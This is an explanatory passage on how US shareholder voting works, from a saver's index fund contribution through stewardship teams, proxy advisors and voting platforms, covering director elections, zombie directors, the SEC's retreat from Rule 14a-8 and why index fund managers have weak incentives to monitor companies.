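# Shareholder oversight through index funds, proxy advisors and AI-assisted voting

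## From a saver's money to a corporate vote

The shareholders of a listed company elect a board of directors, which appoints the managers who run it. At the company's annual meeting, shareholders vote on the directors, executive pay and a few other matters. Few attend. Most vote by proxy, meaning they authorise someone else to cast their vote at the meeting.

For much of the twentieth century, critics worried that shareholders were too many and too small to hold company managers to account. *Mirror Voting* (Hu, Bishop and Partnoy, 2026) describes the reverse problem of concentrated voting power. Small teams at the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street now vote shares in the largest American companies for millions of savers who never see a ballot. The law professors Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon call this agency capitalism, because the intermediaries that hold the shares are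 themselves agents of savers. The chain from saver to vote includes a pension plan, a fund, the manager's voting staff, firms that sell voting advice and, since 2026, AI systems that some managers use to assess ballots.

### One contribution, followed to the ballot

Suppose an American worker pays $1,000 into a workplace retirement plan and picks Vanguard's Institutional 500 Index Trust, a pool for retirement plans that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Like other index funds, the trust holds the shares in its index without choosing among them. It divides the money roughly in proportion to the companies' market value. The chipmaker NVIDIA made up 7.78% of the index on May 7, 2026, at $215.20 a share, according to US500's *S&P 500 Companies By Weight* (2026). At that weight and price, $77.80 of the contribution goes into NVIDIA and buys 0.36 of a share, about one part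 in 67 billion of the company.

Ownership of that fraction has several layers. The worker owns a claim on an account in the plan, the plan owns units in the trust, and the trust owns the shares, with Vanguard Fiduciary Trust Company as trustee. Vanguard's *Institutional 500 Index Trust Financial Statements* list the shares by company. At the end of 2025 they included 25.9 million Class A shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, and 20.7 million Class C shares, which carry no vote. A company's own register usually shows a different name, a nominee for banks and brokers. The worker bears the gains and losses but does not appear in NVIDIA's books.

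NVIDIA's *Annual Review* (2026) explains that an investor who holds shares through a bank or broker may tell that nominee how to vote. When a worker's savings are in a pooled trust, the investor is the trust, so its manager gives the instruction. The worker has no say unless the manager offers pass-through voting, which lets fund investors choose how to vote the shares behind their money, usually by picking a policy from a menu. Large clients sometimes keep the decision for themselves, and BlackRock votes only for clients who have authorised it to. Whoever decides on the saver's behalf owes a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for another person's benefit.

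The worker pays very little for all this. The trust charged 0.0105% a year at the end of 2024, according to Vanguard (2025), or ten and a half cents on $1,000. Less than one cent of that relates to NVIDIA. Institutions with at least $5 billion to invest pay a similar 0.010% in the $1.7 trillion Vanguard 500 Index Fund, according to Morningstar's *Vanguard 500 Index Institutional Select Shares VFFSX*. Hu and colleagues put the usual index fund fee at 0.03% to 0.05%. The manager has to pay for its voting out of such fees, so it has little reason to study any one company closely.

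Inside the fund manager, a stewardship team decides how to vote and talks to companies about governance. BlackRock's team, the largest in the industry, has roughly seventy people for thousands of companies, by Hu and colleagues' count. In 2025 it voted in 20,495 director elections, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Divergent Mandates* (2026). A team of that size cannot research each candidate from scratch, so it writes a general policy, applies it across companies and saves its attention for the hard cases.

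Fund managers and pension funds also buy research and voting recommendations from proxy advisors, the two largest of which are ISS and Glass Lewis. These firms own no shares and have no vote, and their income comes from subscribers. Some subscribers follow the recommendations almost without exception, which is why Hu and colleagues describe a second layer of delegation, from three managers to two advisory firms.

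The finished decision goes as an electronic instruction through a voting platform, the software that links investors, their banks and the company's vote counters. An inspector of election then adds up the votes. NVIDIA pays to solicit the votes, including about $20,000 to MacKenzie Partners, a firm that helps companies gather proxies. The worker's 0.36 of a share is a tiny part of a very large block. Vanguard reported 2.27 billion NVIDIA shares at the end of 2025, or 9.3% of the company, according to a copy of its filing in PortfolioSavvy's *VANGUARD GROUP INC* (2026).

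### What shareholders vote on

NVIDIA's ballot for June 2026 had seven numbered proposals. The first covered ten directors, each voted on separately, so a shareholder had sixteen choices to make. The table lists those items and two more important kinds of proposal that appear only when a company needs them.

| Item | NVIDIA's case | Votes needed | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director election | Ten nominees for ten seats | More for than against | Binding |
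| Say-on-pay, a vote on executive pay | Pay for the 2026 fiscal year | Majority of shares present and entitled to vote | Advisory |
| Choice of auditor | PwC | Majority of shares present and entitled to vote | Advisory; the board's audit committee may keep the firm anyway |
| Shareholder proposals | Four: voting rules, faith-based staff groups, workforce civil liberties, greenhouse gas emissions | Majority of shares present and entitled to vote | Advisory |
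| Charter amendment | None in 2026, one in 2025 | Two thirds of all outstanding shares in 2025 | Binding |
| Merger | None | Under Delaware law, ordinarily a majority of all outstanding shares | Binding |

Director elections made up 69% of the nearly 645,000 items in the twenty years of US ballots that Hu and colleagues examined. Only 2% were shareholder proposals, which draw most of the press coverage. Director elections are labelled "binding", but at many companies a director who loses the vote can stay on because the term lasts until someone succeeds them. NVIDIA uses wording of this kind, under which its nominees serve until the next meeting and until someone succeeds them.

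The third column matters because when an item needs a majority of the shares present, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. In NVIDIA's director elections, an abstention has no effect. If shareholders send no instructions, their broker may vote their shares on the choice of auditor, which stock exchange rules treat as routine, but on nothing else on this ballot. On the other items, those shares become "broker non-votes", which count only toward the quorum (the minimum number of shares that must take part, here 12.1 billion of 24.2 billion).

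A proposal can win an advisory vote easily and still fail when the vote is binding, as happened at NVIDIA. The company's charter requires more than a simple majority for certain decisions. In 2024 a shareholder proposal to end those requirements won 91.12% of the vote, according to PRI's *Simple majority vote at NVIDIA CORPORATION*, an entry in the database of an investor network for responsible investment. The proposal was only advisory, but the board responded in 2025 by putting a binding amendment to shareholders and endorsing it. Holders cast 16.0 billion votes for and 0.15 billion against, according to NVIDIA's *Form 8-K* (2025), but the amendment failed because it needed the support of two thirds of all outstanding shares. By the count in PRI's *Majority Vote at NVIDIA CORPORATION* it had 65%, and the owners of another 3.2 billion shares, several times the shortfall, had not told their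 brokers how to vote.

A shareholder reintroduced the advisory version in 2026. This time the board opposed it, but it passed again, by 14.6 billion votes to 2.2 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Shareholders Approve Simple Majority Voting Standard and Re-Elect Board* (2026). That vote did not change the charter either.

### The meeting calendar

A company sets a record date, and only those who hold shares at the close of that day may vote. NVIDIA's was April 27, 2026. It sent out its materials around May 12 and held its meeting on June 24, with final results due by June 30. If the worker's $1,000 had reached the trust on May 7, the NVIDIA shares it bought would have carried no vote in June. The vote would have belonged to whoever owned those shares on April 27, even if that person had since sold them.

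Most of the work that shapes a ballot happens before voting begins. In the autumn of 2025, NVIDIA asked its largest institutional holders, who together owned 34% of its shares, for their views on governance and pay. Anyone who wants a proposal in the company's materials for the 2027 meeting must submit it by January 12, 2027. Director nominations are due between February 24 and March 26. To place a candidate in the company's materials, a shareholder must have held at least 3% of the voting power for three years, alone or in a group of up to 20. At the May price, 3% of NVIDIA was worth about $156 billion.

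American companies hold most of their meetings in the spring, and this is the main constraint on a stewardship team. From April to June 2026, BlackRock voted on 98,629 proposals at 9,187 meetings worldwide, according to its *Investment Stewardship by the Numbers Q2 2026* (2026). It votes at about 16,500 meetings a year. Divided evenly among seventy people, the spring proposals come to about 1,400 each in three months, though most are routine and the general policy settles them. BlackRock's *Investment Stewardship Voting Spotlight* notes that funds disclose their votes for a reporting year that runs from July 1 to June 30, so the reporting year ends just as the season does.

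### How much of the vote the large managers hold

Index funds held 0.5% of the value of the S&P 500 in 1975, 2% in 2005, 11% in 2015 and 19% at the end of 2024, according to *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy* (Hart, Landemore and Zingales, 2026). The same paper puts the combined stake of BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in the median S&P 500 company at about 22% in 2025, up from 7.1% in 2000. The two sets of figures cover overlapping but different holdings, because the three firms also run funds that pick shares, and other firms run index funds too. The three own roughly 20% of the whole US stock market, according to *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* (Goswami, 2025).

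The three managers' share of the votes is larger than their share of the stock. Hart and colleagues estimate that they accounted for about 29% of the votes cast at the median S&P 500 company in 2024. Big managers vote nearly all the shares they hold, while individual investors vote only 32% of theirs, according to earlier research cited by Hu and colleagues. For example, if Vanguard still held its 2.27 billion NVIDIA shares in June 2026 and voted all of them, its 9.3% stake made up 13.5% of the votes for and against the simple-majority proposal.

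*Mirror Voting*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post in which Hu, Bishop and Partnoy summarize their own paper, puts the share held by index funds alone, across all managers, at roughly a quarter of the votes at the largest US companies. The three managers' share has grown as Bebchuk and Scott Hirst projected in 2019, when they put it at about 25% of votes in S&P 500 companies and thought 40% possible within two decades. No manager comes near a majority alone, but a block of 29% that usually votes will decide most contests that are at all close.

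### Vote, sell, or back a change of control

What can owners do with this power when managers perform badly? The classic statement comes from William Allen, then the senior judge of Delaware's business court, in a dispute over a mining company. In December 1987 Blasius Industries, which owned 9.1% of Atlas Corporation, asked the other shareholders to enlarge the Atlas board from seven seats to fifteen, the most the charter allowed, and to fill the eight new seats with its candidates. The next day the directors added two seats and filled them themselves, which left Blasius only six to win and no route to a majority. Allen (1988), in *Blasius Industries, Inc. v. Atlas Corporation*, found that the directors had acted in good faith, and struck down what they had done all the same. They might well know more than shareholders about the business, he reasoned, but that gave them no right to decide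 who should sit on the board. (Blasius went on to lose the vote itself, narrowly.)

Allen wrote that shareholders generally have two protections against poor performance: they can vote the directors out, or they can sell their shares, and if enough of them sell, the falling price gives managers a reason to change course. Velasco's *The Fundamental Rights of the Shareholder* ranks these two rights above all others. The Blasius affair points to a third protection, which draws on both. An outsider can buy the company, or enough votes in it, to replace its managers, and existing owners can help by selling to the bidder or voting for the challenger's candidates. Economists call this the market for corporate control. Private conversations with executives reinforce all three protections because they carry an implicit threat of a hostile vote, according to testimony in the Senate Budget Committee's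 *Prepared Statement*.

An index fund has fewer options than this list suggests. It must hold NVIDIA for as long as NVIDIA is in the index, so it cannot sell in protest. It can vote and support a challenger when one appears. Allen knew that many scholars thought little of the vote, and he cited the lawyer Adolf Berle, who had dismissed the shareholders' meeting as an "ancient, meaningless ritual". Allen answered that, ritual or not, the vote is what justifies directors' power over property that belongs to other people.

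An AI-run company, one in which AI systems make most operating decisions and shape strategy while people hold the legal offices, would test that justification in a new way. Its shareholders would still elect directors, approve mergers and receive a ballot every spring. But their oversight might be only nominal, meaning that they have the formal power to check a decision but lack the information, incentive or time to use it. A saver's money reaches such a company through a chain of index funds, stewardship teams, proxy advisors and voting software. Whether savers could discipline the company through that chain, by voting, selling or backing a change of control, depends partly on what AI changes and partly on how well each link already works at companies that people run.

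## How often shareholder votes defeat management

Management wins nearly every vote at American shareholder meetings. *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Marchis-Mouren and Lapore, 2026), a report from the Conference Board, a business research group, covers the Russell 3000, an index of roughly the 3,000 largest US companies. From January to June 2026, directors at these companies won just over 95% of the votes on average, and fifty got less than half. Shareholders rejected executive pay in 19 of 2,179 say-on-pay votes, or about one in 115. *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (Cooley, 2026), a law firm's report on the same index, gives almost the same average support, 95.4% for directors and 92% for pay.

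The table compares 2026 with the previous two years. It also includes counts by the proxy advisor Glass Lewis, taken from *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends* (Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues, 2026) and *How Plurality Voting Allows Directors to Stay on the Board Without Majority Support* (Rourke, Wenger and Wendt, 2026).

| January to June | Sample | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors with less than half the votes | Russell 3000, Conference Board | 64 | 57 | 50 |
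| Directors without majority support | Russell 3000, Glass Lewis | 39 | 33 | 28 |
| Directors without majority support | All US companies Glass Lewis covers | 69 | 72 | 63 |
| Failed say-on-pay votes | Russell 3000, Conference Board | 27 | 25 | 19 |

The first two rows cover the same index over the same months, yet one count is nearly double the other, possibly because contested races or abstentions were treated differently. Defeats are very rare by either count. Glass Lewis counted 72 defeats in the 22,635 director elections it covered in 2025, or about one in 314.

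Broadridge processes votes for more than 1,000 brokers and custodian banks. Its *Individual investor ownership and voting is rising* reports 481 directors without majority support in 2024, seven times the Glass Lewis figure. Broadridge counts only shares held through a bank or broker, which mostly excludes founders and executives who hold stock directly. They usually vote with management, so their absence probably explains part of the gap. On this measure, average support in 2025 was 91.8% for directors (Broadridge, *Data and Insights on Corporate Governance Developments*, 2025) and 87.5% for pay (Broadridge, *ProxyPulse*, 2025). Outside owners therefore seem less content than the official results suggest, but they still cast about nine in ten of their votes with management.

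Management loses more often on proposals written by shareholders. Investors filed 622 of these at Russell 3000 companies in the first half of 2026. Of the 398 that reached a vote, 30 won a majority. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (Westcott 2026), which covers all US public companies, also counts 30, down from 55 in 2025. Boards did not oppose every proposal that passed, and the number that passed over a board's objection fell less sharply, from 31 to 22.

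Nearly all the shareholder proposals that passed concerned governance. All eight proposals to elect every director annually passed, with average support of 82%. No environmental or social proposal passed, and neither did any of the 15 about AI. Much of the fall in the number of proposals winning a majority came from the topics chosen by John Chevedden, an individual investor who files about 70% of governance proposals in the Russell 3000. In 2026 he often asked for an independent board chair, a proposal that averages 24% support.

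Average support across all shareholder proposals rose from 24.3% to 27.9%, according to Broadridge figures reported in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026). Average support for governance proposals fell from 38% to 33%, but the overall average could still rise because the number of votes on environmental and social proposals, which receive less support, fell by 47%.

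Boards also lose votes on their own proposals. Cooley counted 47 company proposals to remove supermajority requirements in 2026, of which only 57% passed. About twenty failed, more than the number of failed pay votes. All but one of the failed proposals won a majority of outstanding shares but fell short of a higher threshold.

### What happens to a director who loses

Suppose a director runs unopposed for reelection, and shareholders vote 40 million shares for her and 60 million against. The company's election rule determines whether she has lost.

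Under plurality voting, the candidates with the most votes "for" fill the seats, so a director who runs unopposed can win with a single vote. The ballot has no "against" option. Shareholders who oppose her can only "withhold" their votes, which has no legal effect. Some companies add a policy that she must offer her resignation if too many votes are withheld. She still wins the election, and the board decides whether to accept the resignation.

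Under majority voting, a director needs more votes for than against to win. A new candidate who loses does not join the board, but an incumbent who loses can keep her seat until someone succeeds her if the company has a holdover rule like NVIDIA's. Companies with majority voting therefore often have a resignation policy, which lets the other directors decide whether she leaves. Only a strict version, which Rourke and colleagues call true majority voting, requires her to leave whatever the board thinks. Even then, the remaining directors can ordinarily choose who fills the vacancy.

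Of the US companies Glass Lewis covers, 1,882 (48.8%) still use plurality voting with no resignation policy, but only 22 of those are in the S&P 500. Another 303 combine plurality voting with a resignation policy. The voting rule greatly affects who formally loses. By May 15, 2026, 25 nominees had received less than 50% support, but only ten of them had failed to win election, according to *Director Elections* (Kumar and McGowan, 2026).

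Most directors who lose a shareholder vote stay on the board, and investors call them zombie directors. Castro and colleagues found that of the 63 directors who failed to win majority support in 2026, four had left by late August and boards had rejected the resignations of 11 others. From 2023 to 2025, 234 directors lost, 27 left and boards rejected 28 resignations. The legal writer Cydney Posner reported on an analysis by the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, which found that 40 of the 44 directors defeated in the Russell 3000 in 2016 kept their seats. Treasury & Risk's *Spurned Directors Continue to Serve* (2012) describes a study of 175 such defeats since 2009, which found that 5% of the directors left.

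Rourke and colleagues write that boards reject the vast majority of resignations from defeated directors, but their own counts for 2023 to 2025 are closer to an even split. The bigger obstacle to removing defeated directors is that most never have to offer to resign. Of the 72 who lost in 2025, 50 sat on boards with plurality voting and no resignation policy. Nineteen of the 48 companies involved also had classified boards, which put only some directors up for election each year, so a defeated director there may not face another vote for years.

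For example, the board of a Manhattan real estate lender kept several directors after the company's 2026 annual meeting even though a majority of shareholders had withheld support, according to Hoodline's *Zombie Directors Haunt Manhattan Lender After Shareholder Revolt* (2026), a local news item that relies on Crain's New York Business.

The most common reasons shareholders voted down directors in 2025 were too few women on the board (18%), a poor response to earlier opposition (15%), missed meetings and too many other board seats (13% each), and stock with unequal voting rights (11%). Bad business decisions were not among the top five. In a 2026 case that fits this pattern, 57% of the votes at Service Corporation International, a funeral company, went against the chair of the governance committee after the board restricted shareholders' right to sue on the company's behalf.

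Shareholders have rejected proposals to force defeated directors out. In 2024 Chevedden asked companies to promise not to renominate directors who had lost, and won average support of 14%. In 2026 he asked that such directors leave within nine months, and won 14.8%. Westcott attributes the result to the proposal's removal of boards' discretion to weigh the circumstances of a vote. But when shareholders at two companies voted in 2026 on replacing plurality voting with majority voting, both proposals passed, with average support of 68%. Most investors apparently want to be able to defeat a director but would let the board decide what happens next.

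### Who may put a question on the ballot

Since 1942 a federal rule, now known as Rule 14a-8, has required companies to include qualifying shareholder proposals in the materials they send to all shareholders. An investor can qualify with as little as $2,000 of stock held for three years. The rule also allows companies to leave out proposals on certain grounds. The most disputed is "ordinary business", meaning day-to-day matters that belong to management.

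For decades, a company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal first asked the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), who stated whether they agreed in a "no-action letter". Asking was voluntary, but companies and investors generally followed the staff's answers, as Keel, May and colleagues (2026) explain in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*.

On November 17, 2025, the staff stopped judging almost all of these requests. If a company declared that it had a reasonable basis for leaving a proposal out, the staff would reply that they did not object, without examining the merits. The Council of Institutional Investors asked the SEC in its *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* (2026) to reverse this policy by the end of the season. In August 2026, the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026) ended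 the no-objection letters as well. Companies still have to file a notice with their reasons at least 80 days before they file their final proxy materials.

In September the SEC (2026) proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, arguing that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and intrudes on state law. State law and each company's charter and bylaws would then determine what shareholders may propose. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would also give management more freedom to vote the proxies it collects on proposals it has left out of its materials, and shareholders who objected would have to opt out. Comments closed on November 20, and a final decision could come before the 2027 season, according to McRitchie (2026) in *Lobby Day*. McRitchie, who files shareholder proposals and is campaigning against the change, complains that the SEC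 estimated companies would save $39.6 million a year, about $49,000 a proposal, but put no value on the benefits.

So far companies have made little use of their new freedom to leave out shareholder proposals. Westcott estimates that they left out 22% in the 2026 season, compared with 24% in 2025. Fewer proposals reached the ballot mainly because investors filed about a fifth fewer. The activist group As You Sow attributed the decline in environmental and social filings to stricter SEC guidance from early 2025 and to political polarisation.

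Without SEC staff to settle disputes, a few investors went to court. Six sued over excluded proposals. AT&T and PepsiCo settled by putting the proposals on their ballots, and Axon Enterprise by agreeing to disclose political contributions. Judges ruled on requests for emergency orders in the other three cases, all of which turned on the ordinary-business test, as Grannis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *District Courts Weigh in on Shareholder Proposal Exclusions*, describe:

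- UnitedHealth could exclude a request for a report on the health effects of ten years of acquisitions. The judge thought it so broad that it would take in mundane deals as well.
- Chubb could exclude a request to assess whether it should try to recover climate-related losses from third parties. Deciding when to pursue such claims is core insurance work.
- BJ's Wholesale Club had to include a request to assess deforestation risks in its own-brand products. The proposal addressed a recognised social issue in one defined part of the business and left the method to management.

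These were preliminary rulings on who would probably win, and the courts called the test "perplexing". They still show the expense a shareholder may face under the new system. New York State's pension fund, which won against BJ's, could afford to sue and post the required $20,000 bond, but someone with $2,000 of stock is unlikely to do the same.

Shareholders could have voted against directors for excluding proposals, but few did. Amazon left seven of 13 shareholder proposals off its ballot, and a union-backed investor group urged shareholders to vote against members of the committee responsible. Those members each received between 90% and 94% of the vote.

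Texas has gone further than the SEC staff. Its business code lets covered companies accept proposals only from shareholders who have held $1 million of stock, or 3% of the shares, for at least six months. The proponent must also solicit holders of at least 67% of the shares, which at a large company could cost far more than preparing a proposal. Dell adopted these terms after its shareholders approved a move to Texas in June 2026. Shareholders of Texas Capital Bancshares voted down both a move to Texas and, separately, limits on proposals. Most companies that moved to Texas in 2026 did not adopt the limits, and neither did Exxon Mobil. But if the SEC abolishes the federal rule, terms like these could determine which shareholders can submit proposals at all.

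### Whether rare defeats mean weak votes

The number of defeats can understate the power of shareholder votes, because a board that expects to lose may give way before the meeting. Companies told Marchis-Mouren and Lapore that in 2026 they faced pressure through private talks, campaigns against directors and settlement negotiations before proposals reached the ballot. A director who wins with 75% may also see the result as a warning, since most win with more than 90%.

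Settlements are common, but they don't always show that a company feared losing the vote. McRitchie filed about 17 proposals in 2026 and settled 11, many of them in return for a "right to cure", which lets shareholders correct mistakes when they nominate directors. A proposal for the same right got 3% of the vote at ServiceNow in 2025. The National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative group, settled with five large companies over proposals that they justify the cost of their climate and diversity commitments. Proposals of that kind averaged between 1% and 1.4% when they reached a vote. These companies can't have been afraid of losing, and they probably agreed because the requests were easy to meet.

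Withdrawals did not rise as defeats fell, though they should have if companies were increasingly giving way before the vote. In the Russell 3000, investors withdrew 21% of proposals in 2024, 17% in 2025 and 11% in 2026. Westcott's figures for environmental and social proposals, which draw partly on proponents' websites, are steadier, at 26% in 2025 and 25% in 2026.

The evidence that companies act in anticipation of votes is better on subjects where shareholders might win. Proposals to let holders of 10% or 15% of the shares call a special meeting draw about 40% support on average. In 2026, 19 companies responded to such proposals with their own versions, typically with a threshold of 25%. Eleven offered a binding charter amendment, which could give shareholders a real right to call a meeting, though a weaker one than they had requested. The other eight offered only an advisory vote on which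 threshold shareholders preferred.

Boards have also changed in ways that voters wanted. The number of directors who lost over a lack of women on the board fell from 21 in 2023 to ten in 2025, while women's share of Russell 3000 board seats rose to 30.6%. Rourke and colleagues think companies were responding to earlier votes. But Broadridge attributes the higher support for directors in 2025 partly to looser voting policies at certain large investors. Both explanations may be right, and the vote totals can't be used to distinguish between them.

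In votes on pay, Kumar and McGowan, who work for a firm that advises companies on shareholder votes, say that support of 50% to 70% often matters as much as a failure. They say it leads to more meetings with investors and fuller explanations the next year, and can put members of the pay committee at risk. This is practitioners' judgment, but some figures are consistent with it. In 2025, 28.6% of the companies that lost a pay vote also had at least one director without majority support. Some boards still do not respond enough. Of the 24 US companies that lost a pay vote in the first half of 2026, 13 had lost one before, and a poor response to earlier votes was among the common reasons.

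The strongest evidence that votes matter comes from research on close results. The economists Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe compared governance proposals that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed, since the companies in the two groups should otherwise be similar. According to McRitchie's summary, passing a proposal brought an abnormal return of 1.3%, and each provision a company then adopted added about 2.8% to its value. Such proposals are usually advisory, so investors must have expected boards to act on at least some of them. McRitchie also cites the spread of proxy access, the right of shareholders to place a candidate in the company's own materials, from six companies to about 800. An SEC staff study found an abnormal return of 0.53% when proxy access was announced. Investors pressed for these changes largely through Rule 14a-8, which the SEC now proposes to abolish.

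## Why index fund managers have little reason to monitor

Shareholders who want to defeat the board of a large American company usually need votes from BlackRock, Vanguard or State Street. These three managers earn very little from using their votes well, and some legal scholars think this helps explain why boards so rarely lose. Others reply that even tiny fees give such large managers enough reason to pay attention.

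### Two layers of agents

Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described an older version of the problem in the 1930s, in companies owned by many small shareholders. Each shareholder owned too little to gain much from watching the managers, and acting together was expensive, so most did nothing. Such shareholders are called "rationally apathetic". In theory the managers were agents acting on the owners' behalf, but the owners barely supervised them.

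*The Agency Costs of Agency Capitalism* (Gilson and Gordon, 2013) argues that this account is out of date. By 2011, institutions such as pension funds and mutual funds owned over 70% of the stock of the thousand largest US public companies. In agency capitalism, company managers still act for shareholders, but these institutional shareholders also act for savers. Both managers and institutions may have different interests from the people they serve.

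Institutional investors will vote on someone else's plan for a company but seldom propose their own, even though a few large, expert owners ought to supervise companies better than many small ones. Gilson and Gordon call these institutions "rationally reticent."

The way fund managers compete gives them little reason to monitor companies. Investors judge a fund that picks shares by its returns relative to similar funds. If its analysts discover that a company is badly run, the fund can sell its shares and keep the whole benefit of the discovery, or campaign for change and share the benefit with every other shareholder, including its rivals. In Gilson and Gordon's example, a fund has 3% of its assets in a company and owns 5% of that company. A campaign that raises the share price by 10% adds 0.3% to the fund's value. The other shareholders get 95% of the total gain, though the fund may pay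 the entire cost.

Robert Pozen, then a senior executive at the fund manager Fidelity, described the industry's attitude at a conference in the early 1990s. If Fidelity held a badly managed company, he said, the portfolio manager had made a mistake, and the important thing was to avoid the mistake in the first place. Pension funds face the same pressure indirectly, because although their members can't leave, their trustees choose portfolio managers on relative returns and cost.

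An index fund can't avoid buying stock in a badly managed company that is in its index, or sell the stock afterwards. Vanguard's founder, John Bogle, thought this made index funds the best hope for corporate governance. He said their rule was to "fix the management because you can't sell the stock". *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2019) explains why the managers of these funds might not want to fix it.

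### Who gains when a company improves

They argue that a manager gains little from its own spending on stewardship. The manager decides how much to spend and pays for it out of its fees, which are a small fixed percentage of the fund's assets. If stewardship makes a company more valuable, nearly all of the fund's gain therefore goes to its investors.

If close monitoring raised the value of a fund's $500 million stake in a company by 1%, the fund's investors would gain $5 million. A manager charging an annual fee of 0.1% would earn an extra $5,000 a year. If the improvement lasts indefinitely and the manager discounts future income at 10% a year, those payments are worth about $50,000 today, or 1% of the gain. Investors would benefit even if the monitoring cost almost $5 million, but the manager would lose money if it spent more than $50,000, which would pay for about two months of one stewardship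 employee at the $300,000 a year that Bebchuk and Hirst assume. Many index funds charge much less than 0.1%. At the 0.0105% fee of the Vanguard trust described earlier, the manager would earn only an extra $525 a year.

The same reasoning works for any level of spending. Let *G(I)* be the gain to the fund's holdings when the manager spends *I* on stewardship, and suppose each extra dollar adds a little less than the one before. The investors want spending to rise until the last dollar brings in one dollar, where *G′(I)* = 1. The manager keeps only a fraction θ of the gain, roughly the annual fee divided by the discount rate, so it stops where θ*G′(I)* = 1. If θ is 1%, the manager stops when one more dollar would still bring the investors $100.

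The manager couldn't earn back the money it spends on monitoring by using better returns to attract customers from other index funds. Rivals that track the same index own the same company, so their holdings rise by the same percentage without any effort. If the manager raised its fee to pay for the monitoring, its investors would end up with lower returns than its rivals' investors.

Free riding also affects a manager who cares only about the fund's investors. If the $500 million holding is 5% of the company, a 1% increase in the company's value is worth $100 million, of which $95 million goes to shareholders outside the fund. The manager would therefore spend less on monitoring than would be best for shareholders as a group.

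### What it costs to oppose management

Low fees explain why an index fund manager might spend little on research, but not why it would side with a company's management, since a vote against management costs no more to cast than a vote for it. Bebchuk and Hirst argue that opposing management puts the fund manager's other income at risk, and that its share of any gain is so small that even a minor risk outweighs it. In the example, a vote against management might be worth $5 million to the fund's investors, but it would not be worthwhile for the fund manager if it endangered more than $50,000 of other business.

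Company retirement plans are an important part of that business. In 2017, one type of plan, the 401(k), supplied 14% of BlackRock's US client assets, 20% of Vanguard's and 17% of State Street's. A company's executives can influence who runs its plan and which funds its employees can choose. Cvijanović, Dasgupta and Zachariadis found that fund managers were more likely to support management in close votes at companies with which they had significant business ties.

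Fund managers try to prevent favouritism toward corporate clients by separating voting staff from the people who look after those clients. Bebchuk and Hirst worry more about general leniency toward management, which separation can't prevent because a fund manager can write it into the voting policy for every company. Consistent with this concern, Gerald Davis and E. Han Kim found that fund companies with more business ties voted with management more often overall, though they didn't appear to favour clients over other companies in individual votes.

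Disclosure rules also discourage managers from intervening in companies. An investor with more than 5% of a company may file a short form, Schedule 13G, if it is not trying to influence control. Otherwise it must file the much more detailed Schedule 13D and update it as its holdings change. In June 2019, BlackRock held stakes of at least 5% in 2,330 companies, and Vanguard in 2,004. Proposing a particular person as a director could require them to file Schedule 13D, which would be very expensive because they trade constantly across many funds.

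Bebchuk and Hirst consider fear of a political backlash an especially strong reason for index fund managers to defer to company executives. In the 1980s and 1990s, executives who felt threatened by hostile takeovers helped bring about state laws that impeded takeovers. If index fund managers began tying executive pay more tightly to performance and forcing out weak chief executives, executives would have a strong reason to lobby for limits on the fund managers' power, even if the changes raised the value of the funds by 5%. Deference avoids that conflict and may turn the executives into allies.

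A backlash has since come. Vanguard agreed to a $29.5 million settlement with Texas and ten other Republican-led states over climate-focused voting policies at coal companies (Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs, *2026 Proxy Season Trends*, 2026). That is nearly five times Bebchuk and Hirst's estimate of Vanguard's annual spending on stewardship. Although the states were not complaining about tough votes on pay or performance, the settlement shows how expensive it can be when a manager's votes attract political attention.

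Index fund managers do have some reasons to monitor companies. Many stewardship staff presumably want to do the job properly, and some clients, such as public pension funds, care whether their manager is a good steward. But few clients have the time or knowledge to judge thousands of votes, so a manager can look like a good steward without spending what the job requires.

### How much time each company gets

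Bebchuk and Hirst used data from 2017 to 2019 to estimate how much attention the three managers gave each company. They assumed that every member of the voting staff worked 250 days a year only on stewardship, and spent three quarters of that time on US companies. Both assumptions are generous, so the managers probably gave each company less attention than estimated.

| | BlackRock | Vanguard | State Street |
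|---|---|---|---|
| Stewardship staff | 45 | 21 | 12 |
| Companies held worldwide | 11,246 | 13,225 | 12,191 |
| Stewardship cost as a share of fees and expenses | 0.15% | 0.18% | 0.14% |
| Working days a year per US company | 2.17 | 1.03 | 0.68 |
| Working days a year per $1 billion held in US companies | 3.68 | 1.56 | 1.76 |

Under the same assumptions and with the same number of US companies, BlackRock's present staff of about seventy would have about 3.4 days a year for each company. The relevant documents for one company run to hundreds of pages.

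In practice, the staff can give more of their time to companies in trouble. Bebchuk and Hirst answer that a manager that looks only at obvious crises will miss problems it could have dealt with earlier, and that the total time is small however the staff divide it.

The managers often say that private conversations with companies achieve more than voting against them. But each year from 2017 to 2019, they had no such conversations with 92.5% of the companies they held, on average, and had more than one with only 2.3%. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street also made none of the about 2,600 director nominations at US companies from 2007 to 2018.

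When the managers did step in, it was usually because a company had departed from accepted governance practice. Bebchuk and Hirst read all three managers' voting guidelines and found that none gave poor financial results, however severe or persistent, as a reason to vote against a director running unopposed. This may help explain why directors seldom lose elections over bad business decisions. A manager can easily apply a policy on attendance or board independence across thousands of companies, but deciding whether a chief executive has the wrong strategy requires detailed study of that company.

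### How index funds vote

From 2012 to 2018, the three index fund managers voted against executive pay at S&P 500 companies about 3% of the time. The three largest managers of mostly active funds, which choose the shares they hold, did so about 9% of the time. This difference could mean the index fund managers were too lenient or the active managers too harsh.

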